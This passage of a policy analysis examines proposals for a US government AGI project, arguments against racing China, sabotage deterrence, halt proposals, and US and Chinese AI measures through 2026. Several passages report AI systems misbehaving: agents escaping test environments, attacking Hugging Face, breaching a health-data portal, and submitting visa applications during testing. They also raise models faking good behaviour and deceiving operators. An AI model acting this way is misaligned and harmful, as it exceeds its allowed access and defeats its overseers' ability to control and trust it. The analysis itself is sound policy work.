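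They have three objections to a Manhattan Project. First, a secret military programme would frighten the public. Nuclear power's link with weapons helped to turn Americans against it, although by their count it has killed 11 people in the United States in 70 years. Second, the project would invite a building contest that China might win, since China plans 150 new reactors between 2020 and 2035 and is adding generating capacity five times as fast as the United States. Third, they think AGI will be a general-purpose technology, so the country that applies it most widely will gain more than one that invents it and restricts its use. For example, using AI in a hospital to catch cancers early counts as a success in their programme but would be a distraction in a weapons project.

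The Special Competitive Studies Project's *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, a January 2025 memo to the incoming president, goes further and recommends several "moonshot" programmes at once, modelled on the Manhattan Project and Operation Warp Speed, the Covid-19 vaccine programme. The first would be a computing cluster on a military base in the Washington region, led by a general and overseen by the president's AI adviser. Frazier and Rozenshtein ask for much less, mainly research into how AI systems work and better information for officials.

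| | Chessen and Martell | Special Competitive Studies Project | Frazier and Rozenshtein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power and sites | Expand electricity supply quickly, especially nuclear | Build the military cluster; offer loans, guarantees and equity through an infrastructure bank | No proposal |
| Research | Fund alternatives to current model designs, safety and security work, and national data | Fund the moonshots and AI for civilian agencies | Give academics more computing power |
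| Talent | Teach the public to use AI; send advisers to small businesses | Convene leading technologists for six months, reporting to the president | Hire more AI experts into government |
| Standards | Test models for security threats with companies | Require strong cybersecurity; write rules for protecting weights | Fund the federal standards institute; survey companies' best models every quarter |
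| Other countries | Use diplomacy to avoid escalation with China | Share security research; control exports; prepare attacks on hostile AGI systems | Track the American lead |
| Companies' part | Most work on current model designs | Left for the government to clarify | Build and release models, with voluntary limits |

Companies would still decide when to start and stop training under both Frazier and Rozenshtein's plan and Chessen and Martell's, so neither would meet Anderson-Samways and Delaney's test for a government project. The memo's proposal would meet it if the military cluster trained its own models, but not if it ran copies of commercial ones, because the government would then be only a customer with a secure facility. A government laboratory that trained its own models would be expensive. The memo says that several moonshots are affordable because AGI is not purely a hardware contest,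 but Chessen and Martell cite a possible cost of $100 billion for a single model by 2027.

Apollo is an odd precedent for Chessen and Martell's plan, since NASA decided what to build and was the only customer. They borrow only Apollo's openness and public benefit. Martell's mother, for example, took a mathematics degree in 1962 on an Apollo-related scholarship. They hope that presenting AGI as a peaceful scientific effort will calm China, but China is likely to care more about what the systems can do than about how the US describes them.

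### The security argument

Thierer's essay does not mention espionage. Competition helps explain why American AI has advanced so quickly, but better models are more worth stealing. Competition can also make theft easier. A company that spends months vetting each new employee will release its models later than a competitor that doesn't, and customers will not see the added security. If China steals a model, the company may lose some sales, but the country loses its lead, so the company has too little reason to pay for the protection the country needs.

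The best free-market reply is that American companies can stay ahead of thieves. If they replace their best models every few months, a stolen copy soon goes out of date. This argument holds if the stolen model is only a product, but if it can do AI research, the thief can use it to build the next one. Stolen algorithmic secrets may also stay useful long after any one model is obsolete.

The competition argument does show that a takeover would put at risk the sales that attract investors. Hindustan Times' *Will the AI frenzy add up to anything?* warns that if companies cannot commercialise their research, or if free Chinese models undercut their prices, they will lose their funding and the national-security state will probably absorb the best AI. Harsh limits on sales could therefore bring about the takeover that free-market advocates fear.

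Private ownership also doesn't settle who should protect the technology. *AI's Oppenheimer Moment*, published by the venture capital firm a16z, argues that it is confused to accept a war meant to keep nuclear weapons from Iran while treating the next superweapon as ordinary private property. But private property can come with strict conditions. American companies own nuclear power stations, for instance, and federal rules require them to keep armed guards.

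The government could go further and guard AI companies itself. CSIS points to the Army engineers, military police and counterintelligence units that built and secured the Manhattan Project's sites. Giving a private AI company similar help would answer much of the security argument for a government takeover, if the protection works and the company accepts it.

It would still change the company a good deal. The essay *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* compares AI with electricity, aerospace and the internet. A commenter replies that those industries had no equivalent of model weights, a single asset whose theft would be a national-security disaster, and that security measures would also have to cover the researchers who know the algorithmic secrets. The government would probably want a say in whom the company hired and where they worked next. That is a serious intrusion, and some researchers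 would leave over it, but the company would still run its own research.

Aschenbrenner's other concern is that a company that pauses for safety loses ground to its competitors, and guards do not solve this. Frazier and Rozenshtein suggest using section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president arrange voluntary agreements among companies for national defence. Rival companies that agree to hold back models with certain capabilities might break antitrust law, and section 708 gives them a legal defence. Four companies could then delay models that help people make viruses without any of them losing customers to the other three. But a fifth company could refuse to join, and the agreement would not bind a developer in China.

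## The case against racing with China

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that if superintelligence would let its first owner dominate every other state, a race to build it is too dangerous even for the likely winner. Advocates of a national project conclude that the United States has to reach superintelligence first, because a pause among American companies would not bind a developer in China. The paper accepts the main beliefs behind that conclusion but rejects the conclusion itself.

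### The Manhattan Trap

They argue that the case for racing rests on two assumptions. The first is that superintelligence would give its first developer a decisive military advantage. To do so, it would have to arrive as a sudden leap, because rivals could keep pace with gradual improvement, and it would have to defeat nuclear deterrence. The United States might win an all-out war with China now, but it would not risk losing a major city to do so. A country with superintelligence might be able to disable its rival's nuclear missiles first. The second assumption is that governments understand this and put their own survival above everything else.

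Katzke and Futerman do not claim that either assumption is true. They ask what a race would be like if both were.

Racing with China would probably bring a risk of war. If the United States were a year from building a system that could disarm China, officials in Beijing who understood this would have to act before the system was finished, because afterwards they would have no deterrent. They might attack American data centres and chip factories with cyber operations or conventional weapons, and hope that Washington would keep the war limited.

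The United States could avoid this danger in three ways, but Katzke and Futerman doubt all of them. China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then there would be no Chinese project to beat. The American project might stay secret, but its data centres and electricity use would reveal it. Or China might think it could win the race itself, but that would mean the two countries were nearly level and the United States had no time to spare for safety work.

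Aschenbrenner wants a comfortable American lead so that the project can spend part of it on safety, but a lead long enough for that may also frighten China into attacking. Better security could keep Chinese spies from copying the work and speeding up China's own project, but it would also leave Beijing with fewer options short of force.

States do not always attack when they have this kind of reason to. The United States had a nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 and did not bomb the Soviet laboratories that were about to end it. Katzke and Futerman could reply that a Soviet bomb threatened America's monopoly without leaving America defenceless, whereas superintelligence would threaten China's survival. Even without that reply, their argument requires only a substantial chance of war between nuclear powers, since even a small chance would be very bad.

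They take no position on how likely people are to lose the ability to correct or stop a superintelligent system. But they argue that the danger is greater if the system would give its builder a decisive advantage. A system that could overpower every army could also overpower the country that built it. To get so far ahead of rival AI systems, it would probably have to improve very quickly, perhaps by doing AI research itself. A method of control that worked on one version might then fail on the next before anyone had time to replace it. A race would also draw researchers away from working on control and towards making the systems more capable.

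Even if an AGI system obeyed its operators, they could use it to end American democracy. The few people in charge of it would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, so a coup would be much easier. A fast, secret project would leave Congress and the public little time to design limits on that power.

The argument applies only to people who think superintelligence would be militarily decisive. Chessen and Martell, who expect AGI to matter mainly through wide use in the economy, can ignore most of it, but they also have no reason to want a race. Katzke and Futerman do not object to the United States trying to keep a general lead in technology.

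### A problem of trust

Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence presents a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back as long as the other does too, and races only because it fears being left behind. Someone who thinks the situation is a prisoner's dilemma instead could accept all these dangers and still see a race as unavoidable. In that game each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and end up worse off than if they had held back.

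The payoffs below are illustrative. They show what one country gets from each outcome, and the other country's payoffs mirror them.

| | The other side holds back | The other side races |
|---|---|---|
| This side holds back | 4 | 0 |
| This side races | 3 | 2 |

Let p be the probability that the other side holds back.

- Holding back pays 4p on average, because it is worth 4 if the other side does the same and nothing if it does not.
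- Racing pays 3p + 2(1 − p), which simplifies to 2 + p.
- Holding back is therefore better when 4p > 2 + p, which means when p is above two thirds.

If a government saw a 50% chance that the other side would hold back, the expected value would be 2 for holding back and 2.5 for racing, so it would race, even though it would prefer that neither side did. At 80%, the expected value would be 3.2 for holding back and 2.8 for racing, so it would hold back.

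The threshold depends heavily on the payoffs. If a race were worth 1 to each side instead of 2, because war was more likely, the threshold would fall to one half. Katzke and Futerman's example assigns 10 to mutual restraint, 2 to racing alone, 1 to both racing and 0 to holding back alone. With those payoffs, holding back is the better choice if the chance that the other side does the same exceeds one in nine. This supports their claim that verification could work even if it were far from perfect, but only because they value mutual restraint so highly.

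If racing alone were worth 5 in the table above, racing would have an expected value of 2 + 3p, which is more than the 4p from restraint at any level of trust. The game would then be a prisoner's dilemma. So the disagreement is about whether a country would be better off winning the race alone than under mutual restraint. Aschenbrenner thinks a democracy would be. Katzke and Futerman think it would be too likely to lose control of the system or lose its democracy.

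Verification can change the decision by changing p, even if the payoffs stay the same. If inspections raised Washington's confidence in Chinese restraint from 50% to 80%, holding back would become the better choice. Early warning would help too. If the United States could discover Chinese cheating in time to catch up, holding back alone might be worth 1 instead of 0, and the threshold would drop from two thirds to one half. China would also gain less from cheating, since it would soon have a competitor.

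Katzke and Futerman give another example. A government on the verge of superintelligence thinks there is a 10% chance that it will lose control of the system if it goes ahead, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it stops. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it will go ahead. But if verification cut the chance of China building the system to 5%, stopping would be the safer choice.

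The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms-control treaties are rare because monitoring thorough enough to catch cheating often exposes military secrets. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be unusually easy to inspect, because it would need enormous data centres, which satellites can see, and because nobody would yet depend on its product, so inspectors could leave ordinary AI alone. Auditors, whistleblowers and monitoring devices on chips could provide further evidence.

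Katzke and Futerman seem too optimistic about verifying a treaty. American companies build their most capable models to sell them, in the same kind of data centre that a superintelligence project would use. Satellite images can show the building but not what is being trained inside, so a treaty would probably have to cover the largest commercial training runs as well. Katzke and Futerman concede that verification would become harder if developers could spread training across many small sites or needed much less computing power, but they think political will is a bigger obstacle than technology.

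### Whether winning is worth it

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, begin with the prisoner's dilemma that advocates of racing seem to have in mind. In it, a country gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if both countries hold back, 2 if both race, and 0 if it alone holds back. They then lower the payoff for a mutual race to 1, arguing that its dangers are greater than the advocates admit, and the payoff for racing alone to 3, arguing that the winner may not dominate anyone.

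Under the revised payoffs, racing is never the worse choice for a state. If the other side holds back, racing and restraint are both worth 3, and if the other side races, racing is worth 1 and restraint is worth 0. The conclusion that a state should hold back therefore depends on one country's decision affecting the other's, which the table leaves out.

A country that races gives its rival a reason to race, and may persuade it that restraint was never possible. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that no race to AGI was under way. Governments were putting relatively little money into frontier systems, researchers still moved between countries, and many leading models were open-weight, so anyone could download them. If there was no race, an American crash programme might have started one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not say what a country should do if it is certain its rival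 will race regardless.

Opponents of racing doubt that winning would let a country dominate its rivals, because the necessary lead may be very large. If AI progress were measured in levels, a country at level 30 might overwhelm a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29, and a rival could stay close by stealing models or sabotaging the leader. An intelligence explosion could open a wide gap quickly, but it would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its AI, which would prevent it from dominating anyone.

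One argument against racing is that it leaves less time for safety research. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it. Many safety tests are also worthless if nobody can act on the results. For example, a test might show that a new model deceives its operators, but a developer that can't stop without losing the race will release it anyway.

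Advocates of racing reply that safety research needs more capable models, both to study and eventually to do the research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this may be true of technical work. But they argue that some of the dangers need political solutions, such as an agreement that would stop the loser of a race from going to war, and diplomats would not negotiate such an agreement much faster just because AI models had improved. Their argument is convincing about the harms of moving fast, but less so about whether slowing down serves a country's own interest, since a country that expects its rival to race anyway would suffer many of those harms whatever it did.

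### Deterrence by sabotage

Deterrence could stop a race even if the rivals do not trust each other. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that major powers can deter one another by threatening to sabotage any project that comes close to superintelligence. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, under which nuclear powers do not attack because each could destroy the other in return.

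The threats form a ladder:

1. Covert sabotage. An agent inside the project might corrupt its training data, for instance, so that months of work produce a useless model and nobody is sure why.
2. Open cyberattacks. The attacker might shut down a data centre's cooling and let the other side know who did it.
3. Physical attacks. As a last resort, a state could bomb the data centre or hit it with missiles.

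If Washington expected China to sabotage a US AGI project, it would gain little from starting one, and the same would hold for Beijing. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think that threatening sabotage takes fewer resources than trying to win a race and is less likely to fail.

A visible national project would be an obvious target. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, expect it to alarm other countries, particularly if officials described it as a Manhattan Project. China can at least believe that companies building AI to sell are doing ordinary business, but it could not believe that of a government project aimed at military dominance. Katzke and Futerman add that concentrating the work for security would let an enemy destroy it in a single attack.

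The first difficulty for MAIM is detection, because states have to see each other's progress to know when to act. Barnett and Scher point out that security at the projects would have to be good enough to keep terrorists out but poor enough to let rival governments monitor and sabotage the work. This conflicts with the security case for a national project. If the United States kept Chinese spies out, Beijing would lose its less drastic ways to stop the project and be left with missile strikes.

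Researchers can also make secret progress without a giant data centre by improving algorithms on much smaller machines, and better methods may eventually let developers train advanced systems at scattered sites. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore expect sabotage to slow AI for a while at most. But training a frontier model currently takes many thousands of advanced chips, which are hard to hide. A delay of a few years could still help people working on safety or a treaty.

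Red lines are another problem because AI capability rises by degrees, so two governments could easily disagree about which training run goes too far. Both also have to believe that crossing the line will bring an attack, and a threat does not deter an official who has not heard it or does not take it seriously. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that nobody has a reliable way to work out which threats are proportionate, in answer to a defender of MAIM who might say that careful governments could keep their threats in proportion.

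The most serious worry is escalation. Even in wartime, cyberattacks have seldom done severe damage to a chosen target, and a well-funded project might use large numbers of AI systems to find and fix its own security flaws until such attacks no longer worked. A rival that could not sabotage the project quietly would have to choose between bombing it and accepting it. The rival might also mistake an ordinary data centre for the site of a secret training run and bomb that.

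Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that a race would also raise the risk of nuclear war, and they cannot say whether that risk is greater under a race or under MAIM. This is a fair argument for preferring MAIM to racing, but a weak one for preferring it to an agreement in which neither side has to threaten the other's data centres. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence is worth considering mainly if a catastrophe or a rival's decisive advantage seems close.

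### A project that might stop

Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit focused mainly on the catastrophic risks of advanced AI. They believe human extinction is the default outcome if anyone builds superintelligence soon, and they compare four ways governments might respond to AI.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad government |
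|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries build the means to halt AI development, then halt it | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Companies lead, with little government control | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Countries deter one another with sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The ratings are subjective, and someone less worried about loss of control would fill in the first column differently. Still, even raters this pessimistic about companies think a national project would be worse than company-led development on two counts and better on only one. In their view, it could keep dangerous models away from terrorists, but it would make war and authoritarian rule more likely.

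Critics of racing with China list many ways a government-led AGI project could fail, including some that do not involve a disaster. The project might need more computing power than the United States has, or it might produce a superintelligence that still could not find every nuclear submarine. Either way, the United States would have alarmed China without gaining the advantage it wanted.

They also think a government project might make a halt simpler to arrange, because fewer developers would have to agree to it if the government had brought all frontier development together. If the project concluded that its strategy was too dangerous, it could switch its staff to designing the technology that a halt needs, such as ways to check how other countries are using their chips.

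A centralised project could halt American AI development, which is a modest point in favour of centralising. But its leaders would first have to notice the danger, and Barnett and Scher warn that an advanced AI system could fake good behaviour convincingly. The leaders would then have to give up the power they had just acquired and tell Congress that a programme founded to beat China should stop. A law could also halt every American developer without a merger. Either halt would still need some assurance about China.

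### A joint project or a halt

Some researchers want that assurance to come from building the technology together. Katzke and Futerman cite the Multinational AGI Consortium, which Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed in 2023, as an example of a single international project. CERN and Intelsat are common models for the idea. CERN is the European physics laboratory whose member states share its costs and publish its results. Intelsat began in 1964 as an international consortium that ran communications satellites. Its members' votes depended on their investment, so the United States had the most votes.

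China would probably prefer a project like CERN, in which it would not be a junior partner. But if the project published its methods for building superintelligence, as CERN publishes its research, every government and company with enough chips could use them. The United States would prefer an arrangement like Intelsat's, but the Soviet Union declined to join Intelsat, and if China also stayed out, the race would continue. If China did join, the members would still have to agree on where to keep the model weights and who could order the project to stop.

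A joint project would remove the fear of being left behind only if its members also gave up their separate projects. Otherwise, each could learn from the shared laboratory while building its own system at home. A joint project would therefore need much the same inspections as a halt, and an agreement on how to share the most powerful technology in the world.

Barnett and Scher prefer the halt. They want governments to start by building what they call an off switch: the laws, institutions and technical tools they would need to stop dangerous AI work if governments decided to. Governments would have to know where the advanced chips are and be able to check what the largest data centres are being used to train. Barnett and Scher think even people who doubt the danger should want this ability, just as a factory owner who expects no accidents still wants to be able to cut the power.

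If governments used the switch, the halt might last for decades, until researchers could show it was safe to continue. Barnett and Scher admit this would be hard to arrange and would delay the benefits of AI. They also say it's not a complete strategy, since people would still have to work out how to build such systems safely. Under a less drastic agreement, the United States and China would monitor each other's projects and make their systems more capable only slowly. That would preserve more of the benefits, but it assumes people can solve the control problem while development continues.

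Supporters of an agreement disagree about how much enforcement it would need. Katzke and Futerman think it would need little, because neither side would want to race if it trusted the other not to. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the penalties for cheating might have to be very strong, perhaps severe economic sanctions, and note that there are few concrete proposals. Suppose winning alone is worth 5 points to each side and mutual restraint is worth 4. Each side would then do better by racing even if it trusted the other to hold back. A 2-point penalty for cheating would reduce the value of winning alone to 3, turning the prisoner's dilemma back into a trust dilemma.

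### The US–China dialogue

The two governments have begun to talk about AI, though not about halting it. In 2024 Xi Jinping and President Biden agreed that humans must control any decision to fire nuclear weapons, but little more cooperation followed, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. When they met in Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said one aim was to keep AI models away from non-state actors.

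Chinese and US officials held their first dialogue on AI in September during trade talks in the United States, China's commerce ministry confirmed in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). When Xi visited Washington later that month, the two sides announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said a session would take place by November, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. Beijing said it respected the American wording but used "artificial intelligence" in its own statement, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

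The channel has an obvious use after the summer's incidents. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and Australia says one breached a government health-data portal. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests that an AI agent breaking into systems in either country could trigger a notification. Both governments would first have to require their companies to report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to share with each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gives the example of an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A quick call from Washington could stop Beijing from treating it as an act of war.

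China's public position is broader. In October its foreign minister, Wang Yi, called for China and the United States to discuss rules that could apply worldwide (Xinhua, *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance*, 2026). A ministry spokesman had already said that the United Nations should be the main forum (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

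In a speech reported by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and to warn each other promptly about serious incidents. Testing methods would be useful to share because a government can explain how it looks for dangerous behaviour without handing over a model.

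The competition continued alongside the talks. On 16 November the Trump administration announced new restrictions to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres abroad, and Beijing threatened countermeasures the next day. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, China's account of the meeting called for keeping AI under human control but did not mention the chips. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that the two sides had agreed only in principle to explore an incident-notification mechanism, whose scope was still unclear.

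Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had also agreed on human involvement in any military decision that AI makes. In Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), he adds that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. If both armies kept to this, it would go further than the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that neither government put it in a written statement. Human involvement would also be only a formality if an officer approved every machine recommendation within seconds.

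None of these steps limits what either country can train or lets one inspect the other's data centres, so they give each side little new reason to believe the other is holding back. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's results may already be close to the most the relationship allows, though he sees value in talks that help both governments understand the risks. The two sides scheduled the next round for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

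## What governments have done since 2024

Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* forecast in June 2024 that a US government AGI project would be under way by 2027 or 2028. As of early December 2026, there was no public sign of one. The Trump administration had arranged to run commercial AI models on the military's classified networks, put its intelligence chief in charge of AI policy and persuaded six companies to accept outside auditors, but those companies still decided what to train and when to stop. The forecast has up to two years left, but Aschenbrenner also described steps that should come before the project, and some of those are already due.

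### Stargate and the Action Plan

The first steps were about land and electricity. In January 2025, during its last week in office, the Biden administration ordered federal agencies to help companies build large AI data centres and clean power plants to run them. In *Statement by Vice President Harris on the Executive Order*, Vice President Kamala Harris (2025) called this infrastructure necessary for the country's competitive advantage and national security.

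A week later President Trump hosted the launch of Stargate, a private venture of OpenAI, the Japanese investor SoftBank, the software company Oracle and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm. The partners said they would spend $500 billion over four years on American data centres for OpenAI. Trump offered no federal money, but he promised to use emergency powers to help them get electricity. Stargate's planned spending is half that of the trillion-dollar cluster Aschenbrenner expects. Stargate also strengthens OpenAI against its American rivals, whereas the government project he describes would merge them.

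The administration's AI Action Plan followed in July 2025, with more than 90 proposed federal actions. Most of them would remove regulations, speed up building permits or help American companies sell AI to allies. The plan also proposed high-security data centres for the military and intelligence agencies. Under the plan, agencies would help AI companies protect their models against hackers and disloyal employees. These measures address the security argument without adopting Aschenbrenner's conclusion, since the companies would keep their models.

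### The Genesis Mission

On 24 November 2025 Trump signed an order launching the Genesis Mission, which he compared to the Manhattan Project. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025), the energy secretary must combine the national laboratories' scientists, supercomputers and data into one research system. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, coordinates the other agencies.

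FedScoop's *Trump order calls for integrated AI platform led by Energy secretary, OSTP* describes the main product, a computing platform. Researchers will use it to train scientific foundation models, which are large models adaptable to many tasks in a field. They will also build AI agents that test hypotheses and automate parts of an experiment. An agent might propose a new alloy, simulate its strength on a supercomputer, request a laboratory test and use the result to choose the next alloy.

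The order gave the Energy Department 60 days to choose 20 scientific challenges, 90 days to list its computing resources and 270 days to show progress on at least one challenge. The last deadline passed in August 2026. The priorities include fusion power, new materials and medicines. Scientific American's *U.S. Launches Apollo-Style Mission to Harness AI and Big Data* reports that the mission's central goal is to double the productivity of American research within a decade.

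None of this requires AGI, since a model that predicts how plasma behaves in a fusion reactor could be extremely valuable even if it couldn't draft a contract. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia are among the department's collaborators, but the order did not merge them or give the government control over their commercial models. *Trump orders ‘Genesis Mission’ for AI companies to work on scientific breakthroughs* (Beaumont, 2025) describes the aim as turning government data into scientific discoveries.

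Kratsios called Genesis the largest marshalling of federal scientific resources since Apollo. That may be true of the computers and data, most of which the government already owned. But Apollo had a huge budget, and Trump's order did not set one for Genesis. In December 2025 the Energy Department announced about $320 million for the mission, roughly a thousandth of what Harris and Harris expected the large cloud companies to spend on infrastructure that year.

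Genesis could still make a later AGI project easier, because the Energy Department is gaining experience working with AI companies on machines it controls. Harris and Harris thought the department should probably oversee such a project. Genesis would be a sensible starting point if a president wanted a government laboratory to train its own frontier model, but the laboratory would still need far more chips and many of the researchers who now work for the companies.

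### AI on classified networks

In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to run their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). A military analyst could then use a commercial model on secret reports without sending them over the public internet.

Trump followed this in June with a memorandum telling the national-security agencies to adopt commercial and open-source AI faster. Particle.news' *Trump Orders Rapid AI Integration Across U.S. Military and Intelligence* reports that agencies must use models from several suppliers and build a large amount of high-security computing capacity. The secure computers are the closest match so far to Aschenbrenner's guarded site, but the agencies want them to run AI, not to bring the companies' researchers into a secure site.

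The Pentagon's preference for several suppliers also makes a merged project less likely. If one company's model fails, or the company refuses a military use, as Anthropic did, the Pentagon can turn to another. It would not have that option with a single national laboratory.

Another order in June told agencies to prioritize the cybersecurity of military and civilian government systems, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, adds that the order provides for classified tests of AI models. Officials could learn from such tests that a model is dangerous before its release, but testing is a much weaker power than being able to stop the developer.

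Congress has asked the Pentagon for longer-range planning on AI. The defence act that became law in December 2025 required the Pentagon to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee by April 2026, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025). The committee must study where AI is heading and what adversaries are doing with it, and report to Congress by 31 January 2027. The act did not create a government AGI project, though the committee could recommend one.

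### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, after AI agents had broken out of several companies' test environments, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks that companies should put in place:

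1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from getting into other systems unexpectedly.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor also assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives reports from the auditors.

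If an agent gets onto the internet during a test, the controls should catch it, the internal team should find out how it escaped, the auditor should check the fix, and the board committee should hear from the team and the auditor. No government official takes part in any of these four layers. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties. The text leaves open the possibility that the measures might eventually become law.

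Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The order covers official letters, websites and reports, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). A federal programme labelled "Super Intelligence" might therefore use only ordinary AI, such as a chatbot that answers letters.

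The task force that oversees the accord met the companies on 3 December and agreed on deadlines, according to a White House statement reported by CNA. By 31 December 2026 the companies are to form their internal teams, hire outside auditors and announce a process for putting the controls in place. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for those controls, and they aim to have held board committee meetings to review compliance. The auditors may start work a month before there are standards to audit against. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as nonbinding, so it gives officials no power to fine a company that misses a deadline, though the company would risk embarrassment and the president's displeasure.

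### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the task force, which he called the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's technology chief Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

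Clayton's appointment fits Aschenbrenner's expectation that the national-security state would get involved. Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI* notes that the intelligence agencies had already sought a larger role in evaluating advanced models. Clayton also sounds like an advocate of racing. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* quotes him as saying, "The risk of not being first is high."

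His task force reviews risks and existing ways of reporting incidents, and recommends how agencies could respond better with their existing powers. This is a much smaller job than building AGI. Officials expect industry to remain the main manager of the risks. Clayton, who once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, has pointed to that agency and the Federal Reserve as models. Bank supervisors can be very strict when they examine how a bank handles risk, but they leave its managers to run it.

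*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Force adopted its charter at its first meeting, on 15 October, which gave it 120 days to report to Trump. The report should therefore arrive in mid-February 2027, unless he extends the work. The members also asked the president's science advisers to study cyber, biological and control risks. They did not discuss new laws or rules.

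Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that, under the charter, members will consider whether AI companies should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches, hacks and attempts to get around their models' safeguards. Their report must also cover civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the harm that excessive regulation could do.

Before that first meeting, the Force's leaders had warned companies that they would not tolerate late notice of incidents. An Anthropic model had prompted the warning by submitting visa applications during testing, according to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). Michael is now building a system for companies to report such events. A government would need this kind of information to take over a company's research, but it would also need it just to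 warn hospitals about a new hacking method.

### The Justice Department

The Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November, under a memorandum of 13 October. Its members come from several parts of the department, including the FBI and the National Security Division. The National Law Review lists six functions:

- organise the department's civil and criminal enforcement work on AI
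- keep its offices from getting in the way of one another's cases
- recommend which cases should have priority
- deal with the Super Intelligence Force and other agencies
- continue the work of an earlier AI task force and coordinate the department's own civil lawsuits
- write guidance on prosecutions and on judging companies' compliance measures, and advise on legislation

Prosecutors must, at the task force's request, notify it when they seek to open an AI investigation and before they seek charges or settle a case. They do not appear to need its approval, though the National Law Review expects this requirement to slow some investigations.

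The department's promise to protect American AI from foreign states is the part that matters for the security argument. Prosecutors can punish an engineer who sells a company's training methods to a Chinese buyer, and the threat of prosecution may deter others. But they usually act after the theft, and they cannot make China return a copied model. Aschenbrenner wanted officials to vet engineers before they saw such methods.

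### Grading the forecasts

The table grades Aschenbrenner's claims as of early December 2026. "Not yet due" means that his date has not passed.

| Forecast | His date | Grade | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI brings big technology companies over $100 billion a year | 2025/26 | Met, if chips count | Nvidia's data-centre business took in $115 billion in the year to January 2025 |
| Models beat people with doctorates at raw problem-solving | 2025/26 | Met | OpenAI's o1 outscored experts with doctorates on hard science questions in 2024 |
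| AI gives a terrifying demonstration, such as hacking critical systems by itself | None; before the project | Partly met | Agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, but did not cause a disaster |
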